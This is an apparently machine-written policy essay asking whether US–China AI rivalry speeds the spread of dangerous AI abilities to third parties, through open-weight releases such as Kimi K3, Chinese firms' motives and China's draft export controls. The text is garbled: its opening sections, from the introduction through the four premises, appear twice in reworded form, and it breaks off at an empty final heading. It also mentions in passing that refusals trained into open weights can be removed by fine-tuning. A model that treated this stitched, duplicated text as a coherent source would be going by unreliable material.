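# How the US–China AI Race Spreads Advanced AI to Other States and Non-State Groups

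## The argument that an AI race spreads AI to others

On 17 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a language model that scored close to the best American systems on popular tests, though The Decoder reported that it lagged far behind them on a British test of hacking ability. Ten days later, Moonshot posted the model's weights on Hugging Face, a website from which anyone can download AI models. The weights are the 2.8 trillion numbers that hold what the model learned in training, and they fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Anyone in any country who has the hardware can now run K3, alter it and pass on copies.

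The release came during a contest between the United States and China for the lead in AI. Most warnings about this contest concern the two countries or humanity as a whole. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) names three dangers of racing: a country's rival may overtake it, the competition may start a war, and people may lose control of the AI they build. Another possible danger is that the race gives smaller states, criminals and terrorists dangerous abilities sooner than they would otherwise get them.

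### Terms

*AI race* here means that American and Chinese governments and firms speed up or widen their AI development and sales because they fear the other side will get ahead. The term describes this behaviour, whether or not the two sides want the same thing. A *third party* is any state, firm, group or person outside the two countries, such as the government of the United Arab Emirates, a Brazilian hospital or a ransomware gang in Eastern Europe.

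*Diffusion* is the spread of AI in general, most of it harmless or useful. *Proliferation* is the spread of AI that gives parties an ability to do serious harm that they previously lacked. A clinic using K3 to translate patients' letters is an example of diffusion, while a group getting real help from a model in making a pathogen is an example of proliferation. Not all writers on AI policy distinguish the two terms. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described the investor Marc Andreessen as wanting the "free proliferation" of American open models, which he considered a good thing.

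*Compute* is the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. The *AI stack* is everything a user needs, from compute up through models to software and services. A country can spread AI at several levels of the stack by selling chips, building a data centre abroad, publishing a model or renting out a service.

### Why nobody can take back published weights

A *closed model* stays on its developer's servers, and customers send it requests and receive answers without getting a copy. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, lists measures this lets the developer take after release: watching how people use the model, updating its filters, revoking a customer's access, or shutting the system down. These measures and the model's trained refusals are its *safeguards*.

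An episode in June 2026 showed how fast the last of those measures can work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government issued an export-control order on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the company's two strongest models. Anthropic could comply only by switching both off for all customers. The government feared that hostile actors would get past the models' safeguards, a practice known as jailbreaking. Anthropic replied that the one technique it had seen turned up a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the two sides had settled and access was back by 30 June. Whoever was right about the danger, the order cut off every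 lawful user at once, which partly explains why governments that want what officials call "AI sovereignty" like models they can run in their own countries.

The developer has no such switch for an *open-weight model*, because each download is a complete copy that runs without contacting the developer. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, outside the weights, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out. Refusals are trained into the weights, but a user can weaken or remove them by training the model a little further on examples of compliance ("fine-tuning"). If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, every existing copy would still run. According to Willison, K3's licence requires firms that sell access to hosted models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. That term binds companies that can be sued, and few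 of the people this argument is about run such companies.

At 1.56 terabytes, K3 is too large to run on a laptop, and most people who use it will do so through a hosting company. Willison counted seven providers already offering it on the day the weights came out. Governments can pressure hosts, and hosts can ban customers. Publication is therefore fully irreversible only for those who can run the model themselves or find a host that does not screen its customers, which states and well-funded groups will be able to do before lone individuals. Zhang describes a spectrum between open and closed models that includes releases to vetted users, and places the dividing line at the point where the public can download the weights.

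### The four premises

The argument that racing raises the danger from third parties runs as follows:

1. Rivalry makes the two powers publish, cheapen or export more AI than they otherwise would.
2. Third parties therefore get dangerous abilities earlier.
3. Some of those third parties have the motive, and the other means, to misuse these abilities.
4. Defences do not make up the difference.

If all four hold, racing raises the risk of misuse, and the United States and China could have avoided the added risk if each had been willing to hold back in return for the other doing the same.

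Many statements fit the first premise and show that both the US and China are courting third countries. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then President Trump's chief AI adviser, defining winning as "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". *As the US ups the stakes on AI*, in The Straits Times, reports that Xi Jinping used the Shanghai conference to promise AI as an "international public good" and to launch the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation. Many analysts see the organisation as a counter to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on chips, AI and minerals. The same article describes an unsent State Department letter, first reported by Reuters, that would have warned 35 governments that they would lose their place in a US-led AI coalition if they also joined Beijing's framework.

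But rivalry also makes governments hold things back. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China and then wrote a rule limiting what many other countries could get, and members of Congress proposed banning American companies from publishing model weights to keep them out of Chinese hands. The Carnegie Endowment sorted Washington's views on AI exports into strategies of control, which keeps the technology within a small group of allies; diffusion, which sells it as widely and quickly as possible; and leverage, which trades access for concessions. Fear of China motivates supporters of all three. So the first premise has to be about the net effect of rivalry, and it could be true for only some layers of the stack.

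Few abilities in computing stay exclusive for good, so the second premise depends on how much sooner third parties get one because of the race (the *time brought forward*). Publishing a model shortens the wait directly, while ideas and imitation spread abilities more slowly. Two legal scholars who criticize the race metaphor in Lawfare argue that others rapidly copy, distil and reverse-engineer what a leader discovers, so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. Distilling a model means training another on its outputs. If the scholars are right, even a race run entirely in secret would bring abilities forward for others. But if a firm in neither country was two months from publishing an equally capable model, the race brought that ability forward by two months at most.

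## The argument that an AI race spreads AI to others

On 17 July 2026, the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a language model that scored close to the best American systems on popular tests, though The Decoder reported that it lagged far behind them on a British test of hacking ability. Ten days later, Moonshot posted the model's weights on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can download AI models. The weights are the 2.8 trillion numbers that hold what the model learned in training, and they fill 1.56 terabytes, as Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Anyone in any country with the hardware can now run K3, alter it and share copies.

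The release came during the race between the United States and China for the lead in AI. Most warnings about that race concern the two countries or humanity at large. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers of racing: a country's rival may overtake it, the competition may set off a war, and people may lose control of the AI they build. The race may also lead smaller states, criminals and terrorists to gain dangerous abilities sooner.

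### Terms

Here, *AI race* means that American and Chinese governments and firms speed up or expand their AI development and sales because they fear the other side will get ahead. The term describes their behaviour, whether or not they want the same thing. A *third party* is any state, firm, group or person outside the two countries, such as the government of the United Arab Emirates, a Brazilian hospital or a ransomware gang.

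*Diffusion* is the spread of AI in general, most of it harmless or useful. *Proliferation* is the spread of an ability that can do serious harm to parties who lacked it. A clinic using K3 to translate patients' letters is diffusion, while a group getting real help from a model in making a pathogen is proliferation. Not all writers on AI policy distinguish the two. In December 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described the investor Marc Andreessen as calling for the "free proliferation" of American open models, which he meant as a good thing.

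The *AI stack* is everything a user needs, from *compute* (the chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models) up through models to software and services. A country can spread AI at several levels of the stack by selling chips, building a data centre abroad, publishing a model or renting out a service.

### Why nobody can take back published weights

A *closed model* stays on its developer's servers, where customers send it requests and get answers back. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, writes that this lets a developer watch how people use the model after release, update its filters, revoke a customer's access, or shut the whole system down. These measures and the model's trained refusals are its *safeguards*.

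In June 2026, a US government order quickly led the American AI company Anthropic to shut down two of its models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching off both models for all customers. The government feared that hostile actors would jailbreak the models, or get past their safeguards. Anthropic replied that the one technique it had seen found a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 30 June the company announced that the government had relaxed the controls, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

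Whoever was right about the danger, access could be cut off, and the cut-off hit every lawful user at once. The Straits Times article *As the US ups the stakes on AI* reported that China's open-weight models appeal to governments that want "AI sovereignty", the ability to run models within their own borders. A cut-off like this one makes that appeal easy to understand.

The developer of an *open-weight model* has no such switch. The download is a complete working copy that runs without contact with the developer. Filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers, outside the weights, so anyone running a private copy can leave them out. The model's refusals are in the weights, but a user can wear them away by training the model a little further ("fine-tuning"). If Moonshot deleted K3 from Hugging Face, every existing copy would still work. According to Willison, K3's licence requires firms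 that sell access to hosted models and take in more than $20 million over twelve months to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. That requirement binds companies within reach of a court, and few of the people who worry security officials are in that group.

Access to a published model can still be restricted for many users. K3 is 1.56 terabytes, too large to run on an ordinary laptop, so most people who use it will do so through a hosting company. Willison found seven providers already offering it when the weights came out. Governments can pressure hosts, and hosts can ban customers. Publication is therefore fully irreversible only for those who can run the model themselves or find a host that does not vet customers. States and well-funded groups are more likely to manage this than lone individuals.

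### The four premises

The argument that racing raises the danger from third parties runs as follows:

1. Rivalry makes the two powers publish, cheapen or export more AI than they otherwise would.
2. Third parties therefore get dangerous abilities earlier.
3. Some of those third parties have the motive, and the other means, to misuse these abilities.
4. Defences do not make up the difference.

If all four claims hold, racing raises the risk of misuse, and the two powers could have avoided that increase if both had accepted restraint.

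Both governments are plainly courting third countries, which fits the first premise. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defining winning as "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping promised AI as an "international public good" and launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which many analysts see as a rival to Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on chips, AI and minerals. The Straits Times also describes an unsent State Department letter warning the 35 signatories of an American AI statement that they would lose their place in a US-led coalition if they also joined Beijing's framework.

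But rivalry also leads governments to restrict access to AI. The Biden administration restricted chip sales to China and then wrote a rule limiting what other countries could get. Members of Congress backed bills to stop American companies from publishing model weights, to keep them out of Chinese hands. The Carnegie Endowment sorted Washington's views on AI exports into three strategies: control, which keeps the technology within a small club of allies; diffusion, which sells it as widely and quickly as possible; and leverage, which trades access for concessions. Advocates of both control and diffusion appeal to competition with China. So the first premise has to be about the net effect of rivalry, and it could be true for one layer of the stack and false for another.

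The second premise concerns how much sooner third parties get an ability because of the race (the *time brought forward*), since few abilities in computing stay exclusive for good. Publishing a model shortens the wait directly. Abilities also spread through ideas and imitation. Critics of the race metaphor writing in Lawfare argue that others rapidly copy, distil and reverse-engineer what a leader discovers (to distil a model is to train another on its outputs), so racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If they are right, even a race between closed models would bring abilities forward for others. But if a firm outside both countries was two months from publishing an equally capable model, the race changed very little.

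The third premise requires more than bad actors being able to download a model, because a model supplies only part of what an attack takes. Zhang describes an attacker by technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and available time. A group that is short on most of these may fail even with the best model, while a group that already has them may not need one. The relevant measure is *uplift*, how much more someone achieves with AI than with the other means at hand, and it is probably largest for groups between these two cases.

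The fourth premise is the hardest to judge, because the same ability often serves both attack and defence. According to Anthropic, the jailbreak that led to the June order was a request for the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which a defender would also ask. But Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to cover every opening, and cites early polling in which experts lean towards attackers having the advantage, at least in the short term.

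Whether the race adds harm or only brings it forward also depends on when defenders act. As a hypothetical example, suppose third parties would have gained a certain hacking ability in January 2029, but the race brings this forward to January 2028. If defenders will close the relevant holes by July 2028 in any case, the race causes six months of exposure that would not otherwise have occurred. If defenders instead start work only when the threat appears, and need a year, there is a year of exposure with or without the race, and the race only makes it start earlier. Much of the disagreement about the fourth premise is about which case is more realistic, and the answer may well differ between software, where a patch can go out overnight, and biology.

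The argument's closing claim about avoidable cost goes beyond its four premises because it depends on what the other power would have done. A country that stops publishing while its rival continues gives something up and may delay third parties very little.

### Spread, cause and harm

People often conflate three claims that need separate evidence: that AI is spreading, that the race causes the spread, and that the spread does net harm. Meta's release of its Llama model in 2023 is an example of AI spreading without the race causing it. Scientific American, in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, credits Meta with helping to make open-weight language models popular, and Meta's main competitors were other American companies. Meta has used the threat of Chinese competition in its lobbying, so the example is imperfect, but nothing about the release required a Chinese rival.

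The second claim can be true even if the third is false. Along with the new organisation, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 AI training places over five years and access to Mazu, a Chinese weather-warning system that uses AI. Zhang Tianhang, who runs the World Meteorological Centre in Beijing, told The Straits Times that the aim was to limit the damage from natural disasters and also to "serve big-country diplomacy". Rivalry is at least part of the motive, but better storm warnings seem unlikely to hurt anyone.

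Spread is easiest to confuse with harm in adoption figures. Chinese models' share of the tokens (the units of text that models process) used by American firms on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, rose from 1.2 per cent in December 2024 to 58 per cent in July 2026. This is strong evidence of spread but no evidence of harm, and the American firms are not third parties to the race.

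### The dispute over the word "race"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China "does not appear to be racing towards AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or outperforms people at most mental tasks. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is close, that its leaders have not made it a national target, and that the state's plans focus on using AI in the economy. They argued that the race to AGI is "between U.S. companies", which warn of a Chinese push for AGI to fend off regulation. The Transformer article, by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors, adds that the AI+ Initiative, Beijing's most comprehensive AI plan, never mentions AGI, and that the government has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, as a state-led push would require.

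In the strong sense of the word, a race has a prize that only one side can win. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, call this the dominance doctrine, which holds that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI gains overwhelming power over everyone else. If only one country is pursuing that prize, talk of a race is misleading, and Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that it could start one. Some of the evidence from 2025 is now dated, and the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, have said that they do want AGI. But Rendall and colleagues (2026) still judged that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

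The argument about third parties does not depend on the US and China having the same aims, because its first premise is about what they do. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke themselves accept that competition and rivalry in AI are inevitable for now, which is enough to support that premise. If anything, the difference in aims makes it more plausible. A government that expected AGI to bring lasting dominance would have strong reason to keep its best model weights secret. A government that sees AI as something like electricity, a comparison China's economic planners have made in print, gains when foreigners build on its models. Officials in Washington are split in the same way, and those who doubt that AGI is near are the most inclined to measure victory by exports.

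The objection is stronger on the question of cause. If American companies push the frontier forward mainly to beat one another, the speed-up from that rivalry would continue under any agreement between Washington and Beijing, and the resulting harm should not be attributed to the US–China race. Outsiders can hardly tell how much of the speed-up comes from that rivalry, since companies have good reason to cite China whether or not it motivates them. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One of the officials later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

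## Why Chinese firms publish their models

What American AI companies say about China may have little to do with their real motives, and the reasons Chinese companies give for publishing their models need the same caution. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private and sell access to them, while DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and other Chinese developers let anyone download theirs. The models they give away are expensive to train. *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy, 2026) cites an estimate that training a frontier open-weight model costs about $200 million this year.

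If Chinese firms publish their models because they fear the United States, the argument's first premise holds at the layer of the stack where spread is hardest to undo. If they would publish anyway, an agreement between the two governments to hold back would have to bind companies that have their own reasons to publish. It therefore helps to ask whether each motive would remain after a truce between Washington and Beijing.

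### How much people use Chinese models

Nobody has a full count of the copies in use, since a downloaded copy runs without any contact with its developer. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), uses indicators instead: downloads from Hugging Face, the modified models that developers post there, and traffic through the routing service OpenRouter. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) gives a later OpenRouter figure for American users.

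| Indicator | Figure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads | Chinese developers 17.1%, American developers 15.8%, August 2024 to August 2025 (Meinhardt and colleagues) | Files fetched, including repeat downloads | How much anyone used the model afterwards |
| New modified models on Hugging Face | 63% built on Chinese models, September 2025 (Meinhardt and colleagues) | Developers' adaptations, from serious products to weekend experiments | How many people use each one |
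| OpenRouter, worldwide | Chinese open models up from 1.2% in late 2024 to nearly 30% in late 2025 (Kotasthane and colleagues) | Tokens passing through one service | Private copies, and purchases made directly from a developer |
| OpenRouter, United States | 60% to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, August 2026 (Uren) | The same, for American requests and for open models of every country | The same |

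The OpenRouter figures are the easiest to misread. Two committees of the US House of Representatives warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models, because a company running one on its own machines does not appear in OpenRouter's billing. But companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear there either, and people who use a router are probably the most willing to switch to something cheaper. Token counts also overstate the revenue of cheaper models. Uren writes that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. If every closed model cost that much more, open-weight models with 60 per cent of the tokens would earn about 5 per cent of the revenue.

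None of these indicators measures third parties separately. The evidence on third parties is thinner and mostly anecdotal. For example, Kotasthane and colleagues cite a July 2026 press report that Indian companies were switching to Chinese models to contain costs.

### Five explanations

Kotasthane and his co-authors, writing for the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, collected five explanations of why Chinese firms release their models openly, drawn from researchers and company founders in several countries. They stress that more than one can be true at once.

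The simplest explanation for why Chinese firms publish their models is that they train them far more cheaply than American firms do, partly through distillation, and so give away less. If costs are really that low, publishing may be ordinary business sense and need no geopolitical explanation. But low costs only make publishing affordable, and a firm that trained a good model cheaply could still charge for it. A better explanation is that Chinese labs build on each other's published models, which saves them from paying for the same research several times. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI, compares this to a study group. The arrangement would make sense for any group of firms trying to catch a leader, whatever the leader's country.

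Prestige matters to both researchers and officials, but for different reasons. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that contributing to open source "earns us respect" and that he saw it as more a cultural act than a commercial one. Meinhardt and colleagues also describe researchers at Chinese labs who publish to gain credibility among their peers abroad. Researchers would still want that respect if the US–China rivalry ended. The government wants to show other countries that they need not depend on American suppliers, and it would have much less reason to do so without the rivalry.

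Publishing a free model also hurts competitors that charge for theirs. If the free model is good enough for most business uses, it limits what OpenAI or Anthropic can charge, which leaves them less to spend on their next model. Of the motives for publishing, this one sounds the most like a race between countries, but the targets are American because the expensive models are American, and the tactic is familiar among firms that are behind in a market. The technology writer Kevin Xu explained Meta's release of Llama in 2023 the same way, as an attempt to leave its mostly American competitors without a "moat", or lasting advantage. A truce between governments would not remove this motive unless it also bound the companies.

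The fourth explanation is cheap money. Beijing's capital controls keep household savings inside state-dominated banks, which gives the state a large pool of low-cost capital to direct, and provincial governments hand out vouchers that cover 20 to 50 per cent of the cloud costs of training a model. So many firms entered the market that by early 2026 China's internet regulator had 820 language models on its register, and the price war that followed pushed prices towards zero. These firms were competing mostly with each other. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, has said that after DeepSeek's breakthrough his AI team cancelled their holidays and slept on the office floor until they had shipped a competing model. Competition with Washington explains some of the state's spending, most obviously the more than $150 billion that China has put into semiconductors since 2014, but that money goes to the chip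 industry and does not reward anyone for giving a model away.

Last, free models create demand for things that China sells. Tsai expects open release to bring Alibaba more business in inference, the computing a model uses to answer requests. Alibaba's cloud revenue grew 34 per cent in the quarter to September 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of that to developers who built on Alibaba's free Qwen models and rented its servers to run them. They also expect gains in data centres, electrical equipment and solar panels. This motive doesn't depend on rivalry with the US, and Tsai says Google can also profit this way. The approach works badly for a firm without a cloud business, since foreign users of a published model can rent servers anywhere. Z.AI, another Beijing developer, now offers its models on Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to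 exert control over key tech*.

Kotasthane and colleagues call Chinese open release "overdetermined", meaning that it has more independent reasons behind it than it needs and should continue even if one no longer applies. That counts against the race as the cause, because most of the reasons do not depend on Washington. However, these reasons apply to different actors. Alibaba has cloud capacity to sell, Liang wants respect, and Beijing wants influence. Any one firm may have only one or two of these reasons, and a start-up with no cloud business has fewer than Alibaba. Explaining why such firms publish their models depends a good deal on an explanation that Kotasthane and colleagues reject.

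### The shortage of chips

One explanation is that American export controls might leave a Chinese firm able to train a strong model but unable to serve it to users worldwide. Training takes a fixed number of chips for some weeks or months, and a lab can get them from domestic suppliers, old stockpiles or the grey market. Serving takes chips continuously, in proportion to the number of users, and a mass-market product can need ten to a hundred times as many chips as were used to train its model. Publishing the weights lets other companies do the serving.

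If this is right, US chip restrictions, which are meant to hold China back, lead Chinese firms to publish models that anyone can download. The restrictions would then slow the spread of chips but speed up the spread of models.

Kotasthane and colleagues object first that China has spare inference capacity. They cite industry analysis that found idle capacity across Chinese cloud providers, and note that older chips, or chips made to comply with export controls, can handle ordinary requests. They argue that DeepSeek temporarily stopped accepting new users in January 2025 because it had failed to plan for sudden fame.

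I find this objection weak on their own evidence.

Even if China has a surplus of compute, a start-up may not be able to rent what it needs at a price it can afford. The paper mentions that Chinese cloud providers have come under pressure to raise their rates, which suggests that capacity is tight at least in places. It also accepts that Chinese firms struggle to match the computing capacity that their American competitors use to run models for customers. Meinhardt and colleagues describe DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI as facing tighter limits on compute than Alibaba.

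The other, stronger objection is that Alibaba has the most computing power in China and publishes the most, while smaller start-ups have often tried to keep their models closed before publishing them. If chip shortage were the main driver, firms with few chips would publish and firms with many would keep their models and sell access. Shortage therefore cannot be the general explanation, though it may still matter for Moonshot or DeepSeek. Alibaba has a reason to publish that they lack, because it earns cloud revenue when people use Qwen, so comparing firms in such different businesses cannot isolate the effect of chips.

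### Three hard cases

Meta is the clearest counterexample to the idea that firms publish their models because they are short of chips. It published Llama when it faced no export controls and owned one of the world's largest collections of AI chips. Many Chinese labs also built their first language models on Llama, so an American company helped start China's open-weight industry.

The French company Mistral publishes strong open models. In December 2025, its Mistral Large 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b were the only non-Chinese systems among the 25 highest-scoring open models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare and rate answers. Mistral Large 3 scored 1429, close behind the 1442 of the leading open model, Z.AI's GLM-4.6. It trailed by much more on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, scoring 40 against 66 for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking. Without Chinese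 firms, third parties would still have had open models, but on this evidence they would have been weaker.

Moonshot reversed its position on publishing its models. In March 2024 its founder, Yang Zhilin, said that open-sourcing a leading model would very likely be irrational and that only "laggards" might do it. By August 2025 Moonshot had published Kimi K2, a decision Yang described as part conviction and part tactics. He said that publishing did not help improve the base model but brought in customers, such as a start-up that wanted to build a legal assistant on K2.

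American chip controls began in October 2022, before Yang defended closed models, but by 2025 the competition had changed. DeepSeek became famous in January with a published model, and in June the large technology company Baidu published its own, although its chief executive had been one of China's loudest advocates of closed models. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute this partly to pressure from the success of other open models. The evidence is not conclusive, because Moonshot's need for chips probably grew as its models got larger. Still, imitation and competition between Chinese firms fit the timing better than a chip shortage that already existed.

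Yang's remark about laggards also fits Meta, Mistral and most of the Chinese labs. Lee puts it more bluntly: "They cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share." If that is the main motive, firms should publish less freely as they catch up, and their licences show early signs of this. Terms got looser during 2025. DeepSeek limited large-scale commercial use of V3, released in December 2024, but a month later it released R1 under a licence that allows almost any use. But Kimi K3's licence, from July 2026, is stricter and has a special term for large hosting companies. The shortage account can also explain that term, because hosting companies do the serving that Moonshot cannot, and the biggest of them have to reach an agreement with Moonshot.

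### What the two governments have added

Kotasthane and colleagues read Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai as the clearest statement of the influence motive. It was his first in-person appearance at the conference, and there he launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which has 29 member countries. The day before the conference, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about foreign press claims that China was courting developing countries for advantage, including an Economist article that called China's open-source AI a "trap". According to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, imposing technological blockades in AI development* (2026), the spokesman, Lin Jian, replied that China wanted the benefits to reach developing countries and opposed "technological blockades". He was clearly referring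 to the United States.

Two House committees, both with Republican chairmen, go much further. On 20 November, after a seven-month investigation, they announced their conclusions in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). In the full report, which the House Homeland Security Committee also published, they call open-weight distribution "a deliberate PRC strategy to expand global dependence". They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who wrote about combining cheap technology exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They add that leading developers survive heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute, and that licences like K3's mark the point where developers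 stop giving their models away and start charging for them.

This is good evidence that officials want foreigners to depend on Chinese models and help pay for it. It is weaker evidence that officials started the practice, because a government can issue an instruction after companies have shown that something works. The three companies whose records the committees examined, Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor), are American customers that know why they chose a Chinese model but not why a Chinese firm published it. The committees also received classified briefings, so they may know more than they published.

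Meinhardt and colleagues, writing a year earlier, are more cautious. They judge that government support played a substantial role but was "not the sole determinant" of success, and they describe an industry of start-ups, university labs and technology giants with different business plans. Kotasthane and colleagues found no evidence that the party-state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They suggest that Beijing may have seen the political value of a trend it did not start and then amplified it. That account fits the order of events best, since Baidu and Moonshot moved to open release after DeepSeek's success and Xi's speech came more than a year after that. On this reading, rivalry increases and prolongs open release, though none of these researchers estimates by how much.

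US policymakers have drawn a similar lesson. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 stated that open models have "geostrategic value", and the House committees now want a "national American open-weight initiative". According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, this would combine public computing power, shared facilities for testing models, and "lawful access" to America's frontier models for training. Meta, Google and Nvidia still publish models, but Kotasthane and colleagues rank these below Chinese models in coding and other tests. The committees also want to ban Chinese models from federal systems. Cursor, which built its own coding model on one of Moonshot's, told them it would explore dropping Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

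Fear of China has therefore been an argument in Congress first for banning the publication of American weights and now for subsidising it. Of everything in the open-weight debate, the proposed initiative most directly supports the first premise, because its sponsors cite Chinese competition as their reason to publish more. It is still only a recommendation, but if Congress funds it, both countries will be publishing strong models in response to each other, and third parties will be able to download models from either.

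### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of those that Chinese firms may not export or may export only with a licence. As the law firm Akin explains in Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a firm would need a licence to export the weights, source code or design of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

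- its developer used at least 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights;
- it ranks in the global top ten in certain capabilities when the firm exports it.

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), a newsletter analysis, cites estimates that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth of that amount. Four models, including Kimi K3, passed the size threshold. The ranking test is vague because the draft does not name a ranking body and counts factors such as safety, training efficiency and volume of use, so a fairly weak but popular model could qualify.

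The draft's exceptions matter more than its tests for anyone who wants to download a Chinese model. The draft exempts any listed AI technology that is already public through open-source release or academic papers. Firms that want to open-source a technology that needs a licence would get one automatically, and the ministry says such exports could go ahead as soon as the firm reports them. Selling access over the internet would need no licence. K3 is over the size limit, but the draft would exempt it because Moonshot has already published it. A larger successor would need a licence, which Moonshot could expect to get on filing the form. ChinaTalk points out that the exemption gives companies a reason to rush out large models before the rules become final, so the draft may speed up publication in the short run.

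Explaining the proposed controls, the ministry's spokesperson warned that AI able to write and alter malicious code could threaten national security and "the shared security of humanity" if "non-state actors or malicious entities" obtained it, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*. The draft would ban the export of such technology when it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. It is unclear whether a general-purpose model with strong hacking skills would fall under that ban. If not, Beijing would ban the export of a specialised hacking tool but automatically license the publication of a general model that might do the same job.

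The draft also restricts technology for reasons that have more to do with the United States than with criminals. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing, said that certain countries were restricting China's research while forcing it to transfer technology, and that the list would keep its most advanced work from being "cherry-picked". One provision would count a change of control from a Chinese owner to a foreign one as an export. ChinaTalk traces it to Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. Beijing had the deal reversed. The ministry denies that the controls target any country.

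Rivalry thus gives Beijing a motive to withhold models as well as to publish them. Under the draft, officials would check sales of companies, licences of intellectual property and installations on foreign customers' servers, where they can see who the recipient is. They would automatically license publication, which reaches everyone, including American competitors. This suggests that in October 2026 they still valued foreign adoption above secrecy. But they could later stop granting these licences automatically, and registration would tell the ministry what firms intend to release. In July, officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to a Reuters report cited in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

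In August, Kotasthane and colleagues forecast that China would begin graduated restrictions in late 2028, once a few large firms dominated the industry, foreign customers were locked in, and further free releases no longer did much to lower American prices. The draft came ten weeks after their forecast and was milder than they described. They also expected Beijing to favour members of its own coalition. The Xinhua reporters 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, quote the commerce ministry's spokesperson promising extra help with exports that WAICO members need for training, technology sharing and joint rule-making. Rivalry may therefore widen access for WAICO members while narrowing it for others.

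The controls do not appear to be final. Public comment closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), which the law firm posted on 3 December, still describes them as a proposal. The controls the ministry finalized on 30 November cover legged robots and their software, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国对部分腿式机器人及相关软件技术实施出口管制*. Only the duty to register exports of the listed technologies has been in force since 16 October. Within a week, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

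## How competition makes capable models cheaper

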